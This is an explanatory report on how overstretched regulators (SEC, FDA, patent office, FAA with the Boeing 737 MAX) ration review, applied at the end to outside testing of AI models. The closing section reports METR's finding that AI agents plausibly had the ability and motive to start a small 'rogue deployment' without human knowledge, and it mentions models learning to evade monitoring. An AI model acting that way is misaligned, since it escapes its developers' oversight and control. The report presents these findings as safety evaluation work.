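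The law sets how often the SEC must review a company's filings but not how thoroughly. Deloitte's *On the Radar* calls the requirement "some level of review". Staff may read a whole filing, only the financial statements, or only the treatment of one issue. For 6,000 companies, the rule would require 2,000 reviews a year. With a staff of 300, that would be about seven reviews each, though staff also have to read documents for new share offerings and mergers. With a staff of 200, it would be ten each. The SEC could still meet the legal minimum by reading less of each filing, and the annual number of reviews would not show the change.

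More than 70 percent of companies end their financial year in December, so SEC reviewers receive most annual reports between February and April. *How Busyness Influences SEC Compliance Activities* (Gunny and Hermis, 2019) compared the SEC's work in busy and quieter periods. When busy, the staff sent fewer comment letters and took longer to send them, but they concentrated on the most severe disclosure failures. The study found no evidence that reviewers missed more of the serious problems.

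This result is encouraging, unlike the extra safety reports that followed rushed drug approvals in December. An FDA reviewer must decide on each drug, while an SEC reviewer who is short of time can let a minor fault pass and return to the company another year. But researchers can count missed problems, including fraud, only if they come to light later, for example when a company corrects its accounts. The pressure that Gunny and Hermis studied was also seasonal, and reviewers could expect it to ease by summer.

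Since 2025 the shortage has lasted longer. In October 2025, *SEC Review* (2025) relayed a warning from a group of law professors who call themselves the Shadow SEC. They described a "dramatic, and worrisome, decline" in comment letters and longer delays in sending them, and blamed staff cuts in an operation that had historically run with fewer than 300 people. Gunny and Hermis found the same pattern of fewer, later letters in busy seasons, so the lost comments might be mainly minor, but they might also include serious ones. To find out, the SEC's inspector general could sort the letters by severity, then check in a few years whether companies that got no letter had to correct their accounts more often than before the cuts.

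## Aircraft certification delegated to the manufacturer

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of an airliner before airlines can fly it. Checking an airliner takes far more engineers than the agency has, so it authorizes the manufacturer's own employees to do most of the work. Delegation spares the FAA the kind of queue that built up at the drug and patent offices, but it makes the agency rely on people who work for the company that wants the approval. AI developers also do most of the testing of their own models, though an airliner can't enter service until the government approves it.

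Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people and led to several investigations of this arrangement. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team of specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, published *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* in 2019. Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure drew on about 600,000 pages of records to write *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The Transportation Department's inspector general published a timeline in 2020 and an audit in 2021.

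### How Boeing employees act for the FAA

A manufacturer and the FAA agree on certification plans, which list the tests and documents that will show that a design meets the rules. Someone then has to "find compliance", which means deciding that the evidence is good enough. Federal law lets the FAA delegate that decision to qualified people outside the agency. Under the Organization Designation Authorization programme, it delegates to a unit inside the company. Boeing pays and supervises the members of its unit, but they are supposed to decide as the FAA would. The agency is meant to keep decisions about new or safety-critical features for its own engineers and delegate those about familiar ones.

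Delegation is more than 50 years old, but this form dates from a 2005 rule that took full effect in 2009. Before then, the FAA appointed individual engineers at Boeing, and each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. Under the new system, Boeing chose the delegates, and its managers passed the delegates' questions on to the FAA. One aim was to send fewer inquiries to the agency's experts.

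The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 staff, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, and only 24 of them were engineers. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members. If the 24 engineers had worked 40-hour weeks and done nothing but supervise, they would have had about 38 minutes a week for each member. They also had to review the work the FAA had not delegated, on five families of aircraft.

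The FAA delegated more of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing as the project went on. In 2013 it delegated 28 of 87 certification plans, and by November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. Delegating this much was normal for the industry. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification work on their own aircraft, according to FAA data that the inspector general cited.

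### How MCAS changed

The MAX was an update of an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967. Its larger engines changed how it handled when the nose was high, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. It relied on a sensor that measured the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air.

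At first MCAS could act only in high-speed manoeuvres that are rare on airline flights, and could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS still used one sensor at a time. Boeing had built a safer version for an Air Force tanker, which used at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation and let pilots stop it by pulling back on the controls.

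Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond to a false activation of MCAS within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so it would have moved it about 1.1 degrees by then, and the full 2.5 degrees after just over nine seconds. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic". MCAS could also activate repeatedly, and on the Lion Air flight that crashed in 2018, a faulty sensor triggered it more than 20 times.

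The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure traced who considered these matters before the FAA certified the MAX in March 2017:

| Date | Change or question | Who dealt with it |
|---|---|---|
| June 2013 | Boeing staff plan to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to an older system, speed trim | A Boeing delegate agrees |
| December 2015 | A delegate asks whether one faulty sensor could mislead MCAS | Boeing colleagues, who do not tell the FAA |
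| March 2016 | Boeing extends MCAS to low speeds and raises its limit | Two senior Boeing managers approve it, and FAA test pilots later fly with it |
| June 2016 | A delegate questions repeated activations after a test pilot has trouble with them | Boeing engineers, who make minor changes and do not tell the FAA |
| December 2016 | Boeing's safety analysis of the stabilizer is ready | The FAA accepts it and delegates final approval to Boeing |
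| January 2017 | Boeing's safety analysis of the flight-control computers needs corrections | The FAA rejects it and lets Boeing approve the corrected version |

The FAA had originally kept both safety analyses for itself, then gave them up in the last few months before certification.

### What the FAA's specialists did not know

Three FAA offices needed to understand the 2016 redesign, but only one knew about it.

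| FAA office | Its work on the MAX | What it knew of the redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing Aviation Safety Oversight Office | Supervised the delegates and reviewed retained work | Nothing until after the Lion Air crash |
| Aircraft Evaluation Group | Decided what training pilots needed | Nothing until after the Lion Air crash |
| Aircraft Certification Office | Helped test the aircraft in flight | Knew, because the change affected its tests, but did not tell the others |

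On 30 March 2016, about three hours after Boeing's managers approved the redesign, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737, Mark Forkner, emailed the training group to ask that MCAS be removed from the pilots' manual. An official who knew only about the weaker version agreed, so many pilots flew the MAX without knowing that MCAS existed. The committee could not establish whether Forkner knew about the redesign when he sent the email.

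### Too few reviewers

The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that staff shortages may have left too few FAA specialists working on the MAX. The oversight office had two technical staff for each Boeing programme, some of them new engineers with little experience. The FAA also had very few experts in how people interact with machines, although the safety of MCAS depended on how quickly a startled pilot would react. The inspector general had already found in 2015 that the agency lacked a proper way to work out how many people it needed to oversee delegates.

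The handover of the two safety analyses also fits this explanation, since an office short of time would probably delegate whatever work was left as the deadline approached. But the FAA found time for many other matters. The certification process produced 88 "issue papers", formal records of questions that the company and the agency had to settle, and none of them specifically addressed MCAS. The inspector general had also found that when the FAA checked delegates' work, it often found minor problems such as paperwork errors, so it spent some of its limited time on the wrong things.

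Certification of Boeing's previous new airliner, the 787, took 200,000 hours, according to its chief engineer. Yet two of the aircraft had battery fires or smoke in January 2013, less than two years after the FAA approved the design. A former FAA engineer testified that, during certification, a colleague had proposed enclosing the batteries in steel, but managers left the decision to Boeing's unit, which rejected the idea. If his account is right, a reviewer had already found the danger, and the agency needed managers who would act on it more than it needed extra hours of review.

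### Missing information

The evidence that the FAA lacked information is stronger. Boeing did not update the certification plans to describe the low-speed version of MCAS. The agency received a summary of Boeing's hazard analysis, but important assumptions appeared only in the company's internal documents. The summary also arrived too late to influence the design. Descriptions of MCAS were scattered across several documents, partly because Boeing had revised the older 737's paperwork instead of writing new documents.

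The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that fully informed FAA staff would probably have demanded an issue paper on MCAS. The paper would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the part of the tail pilots use to raise the nose. A draft FAA review after the Lion Air crash found that an independent reviewer could not have understood the whole system from Boeing's safety assessment. Another engineer given the same document might therefore have missed the danger too.

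Boeing denies hiding MCAS. It told the House committee that its employees had repeatedly named the system to regulators, had called it new, and had told the FAA that it now worked at low speeds. FAA staff also saw the expanded version during test flights. Even if all of this is true, the right specialists may not have understood how powerful MCAS had become. The 2013 plan to present it as part of speed trim was clearly meant to avoid the "greater certification and training impact" that, according to the minutes, might result from calling it a new function.

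In January 2021 Boeing admitted in a settlement with the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training group about MCAS. A jury acquitted one of them, Mark Forkner, of fraud the following year. The House committee had found it hard to tell whether Boeing's wider failure to share information was deliberate or poor judgement.

Some of the gaps were in the rules. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* found that the FAA significantly misunderstood MCAS even though it and Boeing had followed the established process. When a company updates an approved aircraft, the rules let reviewers concentrate on the parts that change and those directly affected. This is a sensible way to save time on a new seat or radio, but it works badly for software that links a sensor, the tail and the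 pilot's reactions, because the danger comes from how these interact.

Better information might not have been enough, either. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA knew about MCAS, and its analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet could have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed about three months later.

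### Pressure on the delegates

In November 2016 Boeing surveyed its delegates, and 39 percent of those who replied said they had perceived "undue pressure". In response to another question, 29 percent said they worried about the consequences of reporting it. The FAA's oversight office had also interviewed delegates and required Boeing to correct a problem with pressure. The agency could dismiss delegates who did poor work, but it rarely did, and one earlier dismissal took more than three years.

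These figures show a problem across the company, but the survey had no questions about MCAS, and nobody has shown that a manager ordered a delegate to keep quiet about it. In the cases that the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes, delegates did raise doubts with colleagues, who explained them away. The delegates did not tell the FAA because no rule specifically required it. Boeing's procedures also called for delegates to try to settle problems inside the unit first, and limited the questions they could take directly to the agency. Delegates could have kept quiet out of ordinary caution about going over a manager's head, even if nobody threatened them.

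FAA staff felt pressure too. In a survey that ended in early 2020, 56 percent of respondents in the certification service believed that outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the wider safety organisation replied, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to do so. But investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that while the FAA was testing the repaired MAX, Boeing improperly influenced simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The aircraft was under worldwide scrutiny by then, so a lack of attention can hardly explain this.

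Missing information probably limited the review of MCAS more than a shortage of reviewers did, since more reviewers reading the same documents would have had little chance of seeing the danger. But the shortage helped cause the lack of information, because the FAA had accepted a system in which Boeing's managers filtered the delegates' questions to save the agency's experts time. A delegate who wondered about a single faulty sensor might once have mentioned it to an agency contact over the phone, but by 2015 such a question stayed inside Boeing.

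### The case for keeping delegation

Aviation regulators in most countries delegate certification work to manufacturers, and flying is very safe. Between 2010 and 2018, American airlines had one passenger death while operating more than 10 million flights a year. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that extensive delegation does not in itself make aircraft less safe if the regulator stays involved. Manufacturers' engineers also know their products better than any outsider could, so a government engineer would often have to ask them for the answer.

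The safety record is good evidence for delegation in general but weaker evidence for the company-run system. Many of the aircraft flying in those years were approved under the older arrangement, in which the FAA chose the individual delegates. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers also deserve much of the credit for that record.

The other argument for delegation is cost. In March 2019 the FAA's acting administrator, Daniel Elwell, told a Senate hearing that ending delegation would take roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. That is about $180,000 per person, a plausible yearly cost for an engineer. The agency would also have trouble hiring that many people with the right experience, because a large share of them already work for manufacturers.

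Elwell was defending his agency's system, and his figure was a round estimate for replacing all of it, which few critics wanted. At the same cost per employee, doubling the 45-person office that oversaw Boeing would cost about $8 million a year, less than half of one percent of his total. The added staff would have been enough for the FAA to keep a few more safety analyses in-house and to talk regularly with the delegates working on them.

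### The 2020 law

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It kept delegation but changed several of the conditions that had allowed the MCAS failure:

- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can alter an airliner's flight path without a command from the pilots, including how it might fail.
- The FAA must check the assumptions about human behaviour behind a critical design feature before it delegates approval of that feature.
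- The FAA must approve new delegates individually and assign its own specialists to advise them.
- Companies may not interfere with delegates' work for the FAA.

The disclosure rule addresses the missing information most directly, and it takes little of the agency's time until staff have to read the disclosures. The other duties need staff, and two months after the law passed, the inspector general reported that the FAA was still struggling with limited engineering resources (airfreight.news, *Watchdog Calls FAA Oversight Still Inadequate After Reforms*). The audit concluded that "much work remains" (Gates, 2021, *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*), and the FAA agreed to all 14 of its recommendations.

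The law also set up a panel of outside experts to examine how manufacturers used their delegated powers. In February 2024 the panel reported that Boeing's reorganisation of its unit had reduced, but not eliminated, opportunities for managers to retaliate against delegates.

### Boeing's powers since the crashes

The FAA's most visible restriction on Boeing concerned airworthiness certificates, which confirm that each finished aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. Boeing's delegates could still approve designs.

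| Date | What the FAA did |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Took over certificates for every 737 MAX |
| 2022 | Took over certificates for the 787 because of production problems, and renewed Boeing's wider authorization for three years instead of the usual five |
| January 2024 | Limited 737 MAX production to 38 a month after a panel flew off an Alaska Airlines aircraft in flight |
| September 2025 | Let Boeing issue certificates for both models in alternate weeks |
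| July 2026 | Let Boeing issue all certificates for both models again |

The last change took effect on 20 July, according to *US FAA to allow Boeing self certify ALL of its B737 MAX* (Corry, 2026). *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reports that the production limit had risen to 47 a month by then.

Taking back the job of issuing these certificates was a poor remedy for the fault that caused the crashes. Every MAX left the factory with the MCAS that Boeing had designed, so an inspector comparing the aircraft with its approved design would have found nothing wrong. Inspecting each aircraft was better suited to finding production faults, but it could miss those too. The FAA was issuing all the MAX certificates itself when the Alaska Airlines aircraft left the factory in 2023 without the bolts that should have held the panel in place.

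Alternating weeks with Boeing in issuing certificates was an inexpensive way for the FAA to test whether it could trust the company again. Funk reports that over about ten months, the company and the government inspectors made similar findings. This is encouraging, though Boeing knew which weeks were its own and had a strong reason to be careful while it was trying to win its powers back. The FAA could keep testing Boeing by taking over a few certificates each month without warning.

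Bryan Bedford, the FAA's administrator, said the change would let inspectors focus on finding defects earlier in production. That is probably a better use of their time, since they can see a missing bolt before later assembly hides it. But the gain depends on how well they inspect the factories. An earlier inspector general's audit had found weaknesses in those inspections that limited the FAA's ability to identify and resolve production problems, according to the Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth's *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA’s Boeing Oversight Failures*.

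## What failed first in each case, and which triage worked

An oversight body that is short of reviewers can let items wait, look at each less closely, skip some, or hand the work to the firms it oversees. The table shows which of these happened first in each case. The default rule determines what happens to an item when the reviewer has not reached a decision.

| Case | What arrives | Default rule | What gave way first | When outsiders could see it | Main remedy |
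|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs before 1992 | About 100 applications a year | No sale without approval | Speed | At once, from the queue | Company fees to hire reviewers, with deadlines |
| New drugs since 1992 | Up to about 130 a year in the 1990s | No sale without approval, but a deadline for the decision | Probably depth, near the deadline | Years later, from warnings and withdrawals | More safety monitoring after approval |
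| Unopened patent applications | About 600,000 a year | Wait | Speed | At once, from the backlog | More examiner time |
| Patent applications under examination | The same applications | Grant, unless the examiner finds a reason to refuse | Depth | Years later, in lawsuits | Challenges at the appeal board |
| Share and futures trades | Tens of billions of records a day | Trade at once | Coverage and timely understanding | The crash within minutes, its causes after months | Automatic pauses and a database of orders |
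| Company accounts | Reports from thousands of companies | Publish without approval | Coverage | After a company collapsed | A review at least every three years |
| Airliners | A few designs at a time | No airline service without approval | Independence | After two crashes | Duties to disclose, and closer control of delegates |
| AI models in the US and UK | A new version every few weeks | Release when the developer chooses | Coverage, along with depth | Missing tests within weeks, missed dangers perhaps never | Voluntary access |

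### Does the default rule decide what fails first?

Suppose an agency has enough staff to spend 80 hours on each of 100 applications a year, or 8,000 hours in all. If 150 applications start arriving each year and the staff doesn't grow, the agency has four choices:

- keep spending 80 hours on each, and let the queue grow by 50 a year
- cut the time for each application to about 53 hours
- review 100 and let the other 50 through unread
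- have the applicants' own staff do the missing 4,000 hours of work

The default rule removes some of these choices. When nothing can proceed without approval, the agency can't let items through unread. Officials who would be blamed for a dangerous product are also reluctant to spend fewer hours on each review, so the queue grows. A firm deadline stops the queue from growing, but reviews get shorter. When firms can act without approval, nobody has to wait, but the agency misses more of what happens. If this reasoning is right, the default rule largely determines what fails first.

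The FDA and the patent office offer the best tests because each has done much the same job under two different rules. At the FDA, delay was the first failure, and the fees and deadlines introduced in 1992 fixed much of it. The predicted loss of depth in reviews is harder to establish. Approvals clearly bunched at the deadline, but *Time Enough for Safety*, by Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, disputed the 2012 finding that these approvals led to more safety problems. It argued that the 2012 study had omitted obvious confounding variables and used data with clear errors. With its own data and controls, it found the link "neither robust nor statistically significant". Lanthier and Nardinelli were not neutral, since they had also signed the FDA's rebuttal of the 2008 study. Some loss of depth is still more likely than not, because the similar pattern in December approvals comes from different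 data.

At the patent office, the number of unexamined applications rose from 576,103 in 2020 to 837,928 in January 2025, according to AGA (2026), an association of government accountants. The wait for an examiner's first letter rose from 14.8 months to 20.5. Dividing the backlog by the wait suggests that examiners opened roughly 470,000 applications a year at the start and 490,000 at the end. Their pace stayed about the same while the backlog grew by 45 percent, so the office let the extra applications wait instead of cutting the hours spent on each one.

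Examination was already shallow by then because examiners had too little time, and managers had set most of their hours in 1976. The default rule explains only why an examiner who runs out of time grants a patent.

The SEC's review of company accounts fits the hypothesis well. Before 2002 the SEC could leave a large company's accounts unread for years. Congress then protected coverage with the three-year rule, and the staff cuts of 2025 reportedly led to fewer and later comment letters instead of gaps in coverage. The FDA's deadlines may have had a similar effect, since they protected the speed of each review but not its depth.

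AI model testing also fits the pattern, but only if the release date counts as a deadline. No law makes developers wait for outside tests, so some models get none, as expected. Testers who get a model early must finish before a launch they can't postpone, so those tests are also less thorough.

Aircraft certification doesn't fit the hypothesis that compulsory approval leads to delay when reviewers are scarce. An airliner needs approval, so a shortage of engineers at the FAA should have produced a queue. The FAA avoided one by letting Boeing's employees do most of the certification work. The FDA couldn't do the same because drug companies can't approve their own drugs. The hypothesis therefore holds only if the agency has to do the reviewing itself. Even with that condition, it would not fully explain the 737 MAX, because the FAA was shorter of information about the flight-control software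 than of staff time.

Investigators of the Flash Crash lacked records they could match, as well as time. The default rule is a good guide to where a shortage of attention will do damage, but it can't show whether attention is what an agency lacks.

### Why delay gets attention before shallow review

An applicant knows how long it has waited and usually has a lawyer to complain about the delay, while a person harmed by a shallow review may never learn that the review was shallow. Carpenter and colleagues point out that anyone can see a missed deadline, and that Congress can punish it quickly by cutting an agency's funding. The damage from a poor decision is uncertain, hard to measure and slow to appear.

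Reportedly, businesses in the United States and Canada have pressed for time limits on border checks, and nonprofit groups have built an archive of border waiting times. Nobody could build a similar archive of the smugglers whom hurried guards let through.

The law also offers more help to people who are kept waiting than to people put at risk by a cursory review. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* explains that people hurt by an agency's delay can sue to make it take an action the law requires. A patient, however, can't ask a court to order a more careful review of a drug that nobody yet suspects is harmful.

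This can be reconciled with Olson's account of the FDA before 1992, when officials feared blame for a harmful drug more than complaints about delay. A disastrous approval attracts enormous attention, but most shallow reviews don't end in disaster. Delay became much more visible once AIDS activists and drug companies organised against it.

The timing of reform adds to the bias. Congress renews the drug fees every five years. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites a study that found half of all new black-box warnings came within seven years of a drug's introduction. At each renewal, Congress therefore has nearly complete figures on how fast the FDA worked, while most of the warnings that recently approved drugs will eventually receive have not yet appeared.

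The patent office's new leaders made its backlog a priority in early 2025. That April, GAO's *Patent Office Should Strengthen Its Efforts to Address Persistent Examination and Quality* (2025) reported on focus groups with nearly 50 examiners, who said they put output ahead of quality. GAO had raised the same problem almost a decade earlier, according to Bloomberg Government's *Patent Office Focuses on Backlog as GAO Flags Quality Issues* (2025).

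The patent office then cut the average wait for appeals from 28 months in May 2025 to just over nine in April 2026. IPWatchdog's *USPTO Stats Show IPR Institution Rate Has Plummeted by 43%* (2026) also reports that the share of challenges to granted patents that the office agreed to hear fell from about 65 percent in October 2024 to 37 percent in February 2026. Shorter waits benefit inventors, but the office has no equally simple figure for how many bad patents survived because nobody heard the challenge.

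Shallow review can attract attention quickly if the harm is sudden and traceable to one product or event. Exchanges introduced trading pauses about five weeks after the Flash Crash, and Congress changed aircraft certification less than two years after the second MAX crash. Such reforms tend to focus on what the public has just seen. For example, the FAA took back the final inspection of each MAX, although the fault had been in the design.

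An agency could make shallow review easier to see by checking a random sample of its own decisions. If a second examiner spent 38 hours, twice the average, on each of 2,000 randomly chosen patent grants, the work would take 76,000 hours and cost about $6 million a year at the $81 an hour implied by Frakes and Wasserman's estimates. That is less than 1 percent of the cost of doubling every examiner's time. The patent office could then publish an error rate next to the length of its queue.

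### Which ways of rationing attention worked

The table ranks six methods by the strength of the evidence that they improved results, not by how many hours they save.

| Method | Reviewer hours | Errors caught or missed | Time to take effect | How people can game it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra paid capacity | Adds hours | More time improved patents, while the effect on drug safety is unclear | Two to five years | Those who pay steer money towards work they want | Strong for speed, moderate for quality |
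| Automatic stops | Replace work that people could never do | Block absurd trades, but also stop harmless ones | Weeks for a crude version, years for a better one | Traders act before the stop | Moderate for blocking bad trades, mixed for calming markets |
| Second looks | Save hours by concentrating on items that matter | Cancel many bad patents, often after some harm | About a year per case | The agency can refuse to look | Moderate |
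| Risk-based selection with a minimum frequency | Saves about two-thirds of the work of yearly reviews, if the minimum is every three years | Seems to keep severe faults in view | Up to one full cycle | Reviewers skim to meet the minimum | Limited |
| Priority lanes | Save none | No clear effect | At once | Firms pay or lobby for a place | Strong that chosen items move faster, weak that results improve overall |
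| Delegation | Saves a great deal | Missed the danger in the MAX software | Years to set up | Employers put pressure on delegates | Weak and conflicting |

Extra paid capacity comes first because it worked for new drugs and again for generics. The patent evidence covers quality as well as speed. Frakes and Wasserman found that the quality of drug patents on secondary features improved after every examiner received two more hours per application.

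The main doubt is whether extra funding works without deadlines, since the FDA got both together. Carpenter's team argued in 2008, in a passage quoted by Psychiatric Times, that "relying more on staffing and less on deadlines" would keep reviews just as efficient without the added risk. That is plausible but untested, because the FDA has never had a large influx of reviewers without deadlines. Extra time can also be wasted, and *What Litigators Can Teach the Patent Office About Pharmaceutical Patents* cites examiners' cut-and-paste rejections as a reason not to assume that it will produce more thorough work.

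Automatic stops rank second mainly because price bands prevent absurd trades like those of 2010 without anyone reading an order. But they need careful design. Hughes, in *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the "Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan*, studied a change in how exchanges choose a share's first reference price when it doesn't trade in the opening auction. Trading pauses fell by more than 75 percent after the change, which suggests that many earlier pauses had little to do with real trouble.

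The SEC did not approve price bands until 31 May 2012, almost two years after the first single-stock pauses, according to its *Investor Bulletin*. The bands still have flaws. The LULD Plan's *LULD 2025 Annual Report* found that some securities can spend a significant part of the day in a "straddle state", in which one of the best available prices is outside the band but trading has not paused.

Studies disagree about whether pauses calm a market. *How effective are trading pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2019) compared order books on Nasdaq and found that pauses helped traders settle on a price during the break but made prices more volatile afterwards. The rule also changed how people traded before a pause, which is a form of gaming even if unintended.

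Kasahara and Yamada (2026), in *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses*, found the opposite in Tokyo, where volatility fell after a pause and the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed. The Tokyo exchange sets its limits in yen, so the percentage move that triggers a pause varies with the share price. A limit of 100 yen, for example, is 10 percent of a 1,000-yen share but only 6.7 percent of a 1,500-yen share. This variation gives the researchers a good way to separate the effect of a pause from the effect of the bad news that triggered it. The two markets have different rules, so both results may be right. Both studies found that pauses help traders work out a price.

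Traders need information to do that. On 24 August 2015, when the pauses made matters worse, nearly half of the securities held by exchange-traded funds did not start trading when the New York Stock Exchange opened, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*.

Second looks spare reviewers from spending hours on items that never matter. The patent appeal board's record shows that they also find errors, although challengers choose the weakest patents. Their main weakness is that an agency can ration them too. The patent office began to restrict the board's reviews with a March 2025 memorandum, "Interim Processes for PTAB Workload Management", according to Mondaq's *USPTO Continues Trend of Limiting Availability of Inter Partes Review Proceedings*.

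Companies soon filed far fewer petitions, with 1,361 in fiscal 2025 but only 355 in the first nine months of fiscal 2026, according to Manatt's *The PTAB Shake-Up One Year Later* (2026). Many turned to an older procedure called re-examination, which drew 569 requests in the first half of 2026, about 360 more than a year earlier. The average six-month total of petitions fell by roughly 440, so re-examination replaced about four-fifths of the lost petitions by number. But re-examination has no legal time limit, and the challenger has little say after making the request. The restrictions therefore reduced the quality of second looks more than the demand for them. The restrictions may soon become firmer, since the USPTO's (2025) proposed rule has reached its final White House review, according to Fish & Richardson's *USPTO's Proposed IPR Institution Rule Advances to Final Review*.

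A second look can also come too late. After the first MAX crash, the FAA began a review of how it had certified the aircraft's software. Managers were still considering the draft when the second aircraft crashed, and Gates reported that they never finished it because they "considered it overtaken by events". The FDA had a similar problem with confirmatory trials that ran years behind schedule. Second looks work best when somebody has a reason to ask for one, a deadline for finishing it, and the power to act on the result.

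In theory, risk-based selection with a minimum frequency lets an agency concentrate on likely trouble without ignoring firms that merely look safe, but the evidence for it is limited. Gunny and Hermis found that SEC staff kept their attention on severe faults in busy seasons, but they did not test the three-year minimum. The aviation case is only a warning about going without such a system. In October 2015, three years before the first MAX crash, the Transportation Department's inspector general criticised the FAA's supervision of company delegates in an audit, *FAA Lacks an Effective Staffing Model and Risk-Based Oversight Process*. A better process might have led the FAA to the MAX software, but only if someone had recognised it as a high risk.

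Priority lanes speed up review of the items inside them. They save no reviewer time, so they help overall only if those items matter more than the ones that wait longer as a result. Ranking drugs by their benefit to patients meets that test better than selling places in the queue.

The evidence does not clearly show that faster review makes approvals less safe. When Carpenter and colleagues controlled for approvals close to the deadline, priority drugs had 1.54 times the odds of a new black-box warning. The 95 percent confidence interval, calculated from their standard errors, runs from about 0.6 to 4.2, which is compatible with either no effect or a large one. The FDA's 2017 study found more warnings among priority drugs, but that may be because they treat more serious illnesses.

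Delegation can save more hours than any other method that still involves human review, and aviation's long safety record counts in its favour. It ranks last because nobody has separated its effect from everything else that makes flying safe, and because it is easy to abuse. The Senate Commerce Committee heard from a whistleblower who had to prepare GE's engines for tests and also conduct those tests for the FAA. Even an honest delegate in that position could interpret a doubtful result in the most favourable way.

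Withdrawing and restoring delegated powers also requires judgement. The inspector general urged the FAA to set "specific and measurable criteria" for Boeing to meet before it regained those powers. The FAA agreed to do so by 30 September 2025, according to the Senate Commerce Committee, and that month it let Boeing resume issuing some certificates. The terms are even looser in AI. When President Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" in September 2026, his administration did not say how it would monitor them, ABC News reported.

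### Limits of the comparison

The cases differ in ways that affect which methods can work.

| Case | Number of items | Can anyone undo the harm? | How quickly standards change | Can the regulator compel information? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | About 100 a year | Withdrawal prevents further harm | Slowly | Yes, by refusing approval |
| Patents | About 600,000 a year | The office or a court can cancel a patent, but buyers may never recover what they overpaid | Slowly, with occasional shifts by the courts | Partly, since examiners must find most earlier inventions themselves |
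| Trades | Billions of records a day | Exchanges can cancel some trades soon afterwards | Traders' tactics change faster than the rules | Yes |
| Airliners | A few designs at a time | Grounding prevents further harm | Slowly | Yes, if the FAA knows what to ask for |
| AI models | Dozens a year | A developer can withdraw a model it hosts, but not copies that others have downloaded | Tests can become too easy within a year | Generally not in the US or UK, but yes in the EU |

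Automatic stops suit markets because a computer can apply the same limit to billions of similar orders, but no equally simple rule could approve an airliner. The small number of designs also makes a mistake more serious, because a design flaw affects every aircraft of that type. More than 530 million passengers flew on Boeing aircraft in 2023, according to DOT OIG (2024).

The value of a second review depends mostly on whether the harm can be reversed. An appeal board can cancel a patent ten years late and still lower prices from then on. A review that ends after an aircraft has crashed can protect only future passengers, so a thorough first review matters much more in aviation than in most patent cases.

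Paying for more reviewers works only if the standards they apply are stable. A drug reviewer trained in 1993 could use the same skills in 1997, so the FDA had time to build up its staff. If AI models' time horizons (the length of tasks they can complete) keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will be about a hundred times longer after two years. By then, an AI testing body that took two years to hire and train people would need them to do different work from what it hired them for.

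The power to compel information affects every method in the ranking. A drug company that withholds data can't sell its drug, so an additional FDA reviewer nearly always has data to review. Private AI testers have no such power, and hiring more staff would not give them deep access to a company's internal systems. METR noted after examining GPT-5.6 Sol that testers would need such access to check whether the company's models were learning to evade monitoring.

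The choice of cases also limits the comparison. These institutions are mostly American, and researchers and investigators studied them partly because something had gone wrong. An agency that handled a sudden rise in work without trouble would have prompted few studies. Uneven records also limit the ranking of methods. Drug and patent offices record the date of every decision, so researchers can measure what extra staff or hours achieved there. Nobody keeps comparable records of the problems that a company's own engineers found and fixed before the FAA saw them, so delegation may work better than its ranking suggests.

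## Ways to ration review of AI models

AI testers can't simply copy the FDA's remedy of more reviewers and firm deadlines, but they can change what they review and when, have machines do some of the reading, or press for new models to come out more slowly. Developers and testers tried most of these ideas in 2026, usually without legal backing.

### Reviewing companies instead of models

In May 2026 METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, which assessed four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) instead of a single model nearing release. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) had described the plan to judge each company "as an entity" at regular intervals and combine the results into a public report on the whole industry. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information, including how their staff used those models.

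METR asked whether a company's AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) could do serious harm, whether they would try, and whether the company could stop them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from a company that was actively investigating. Testing a single model through an API could not have supported this conclusion, because it depends partly on the company's ability to stop the agents.

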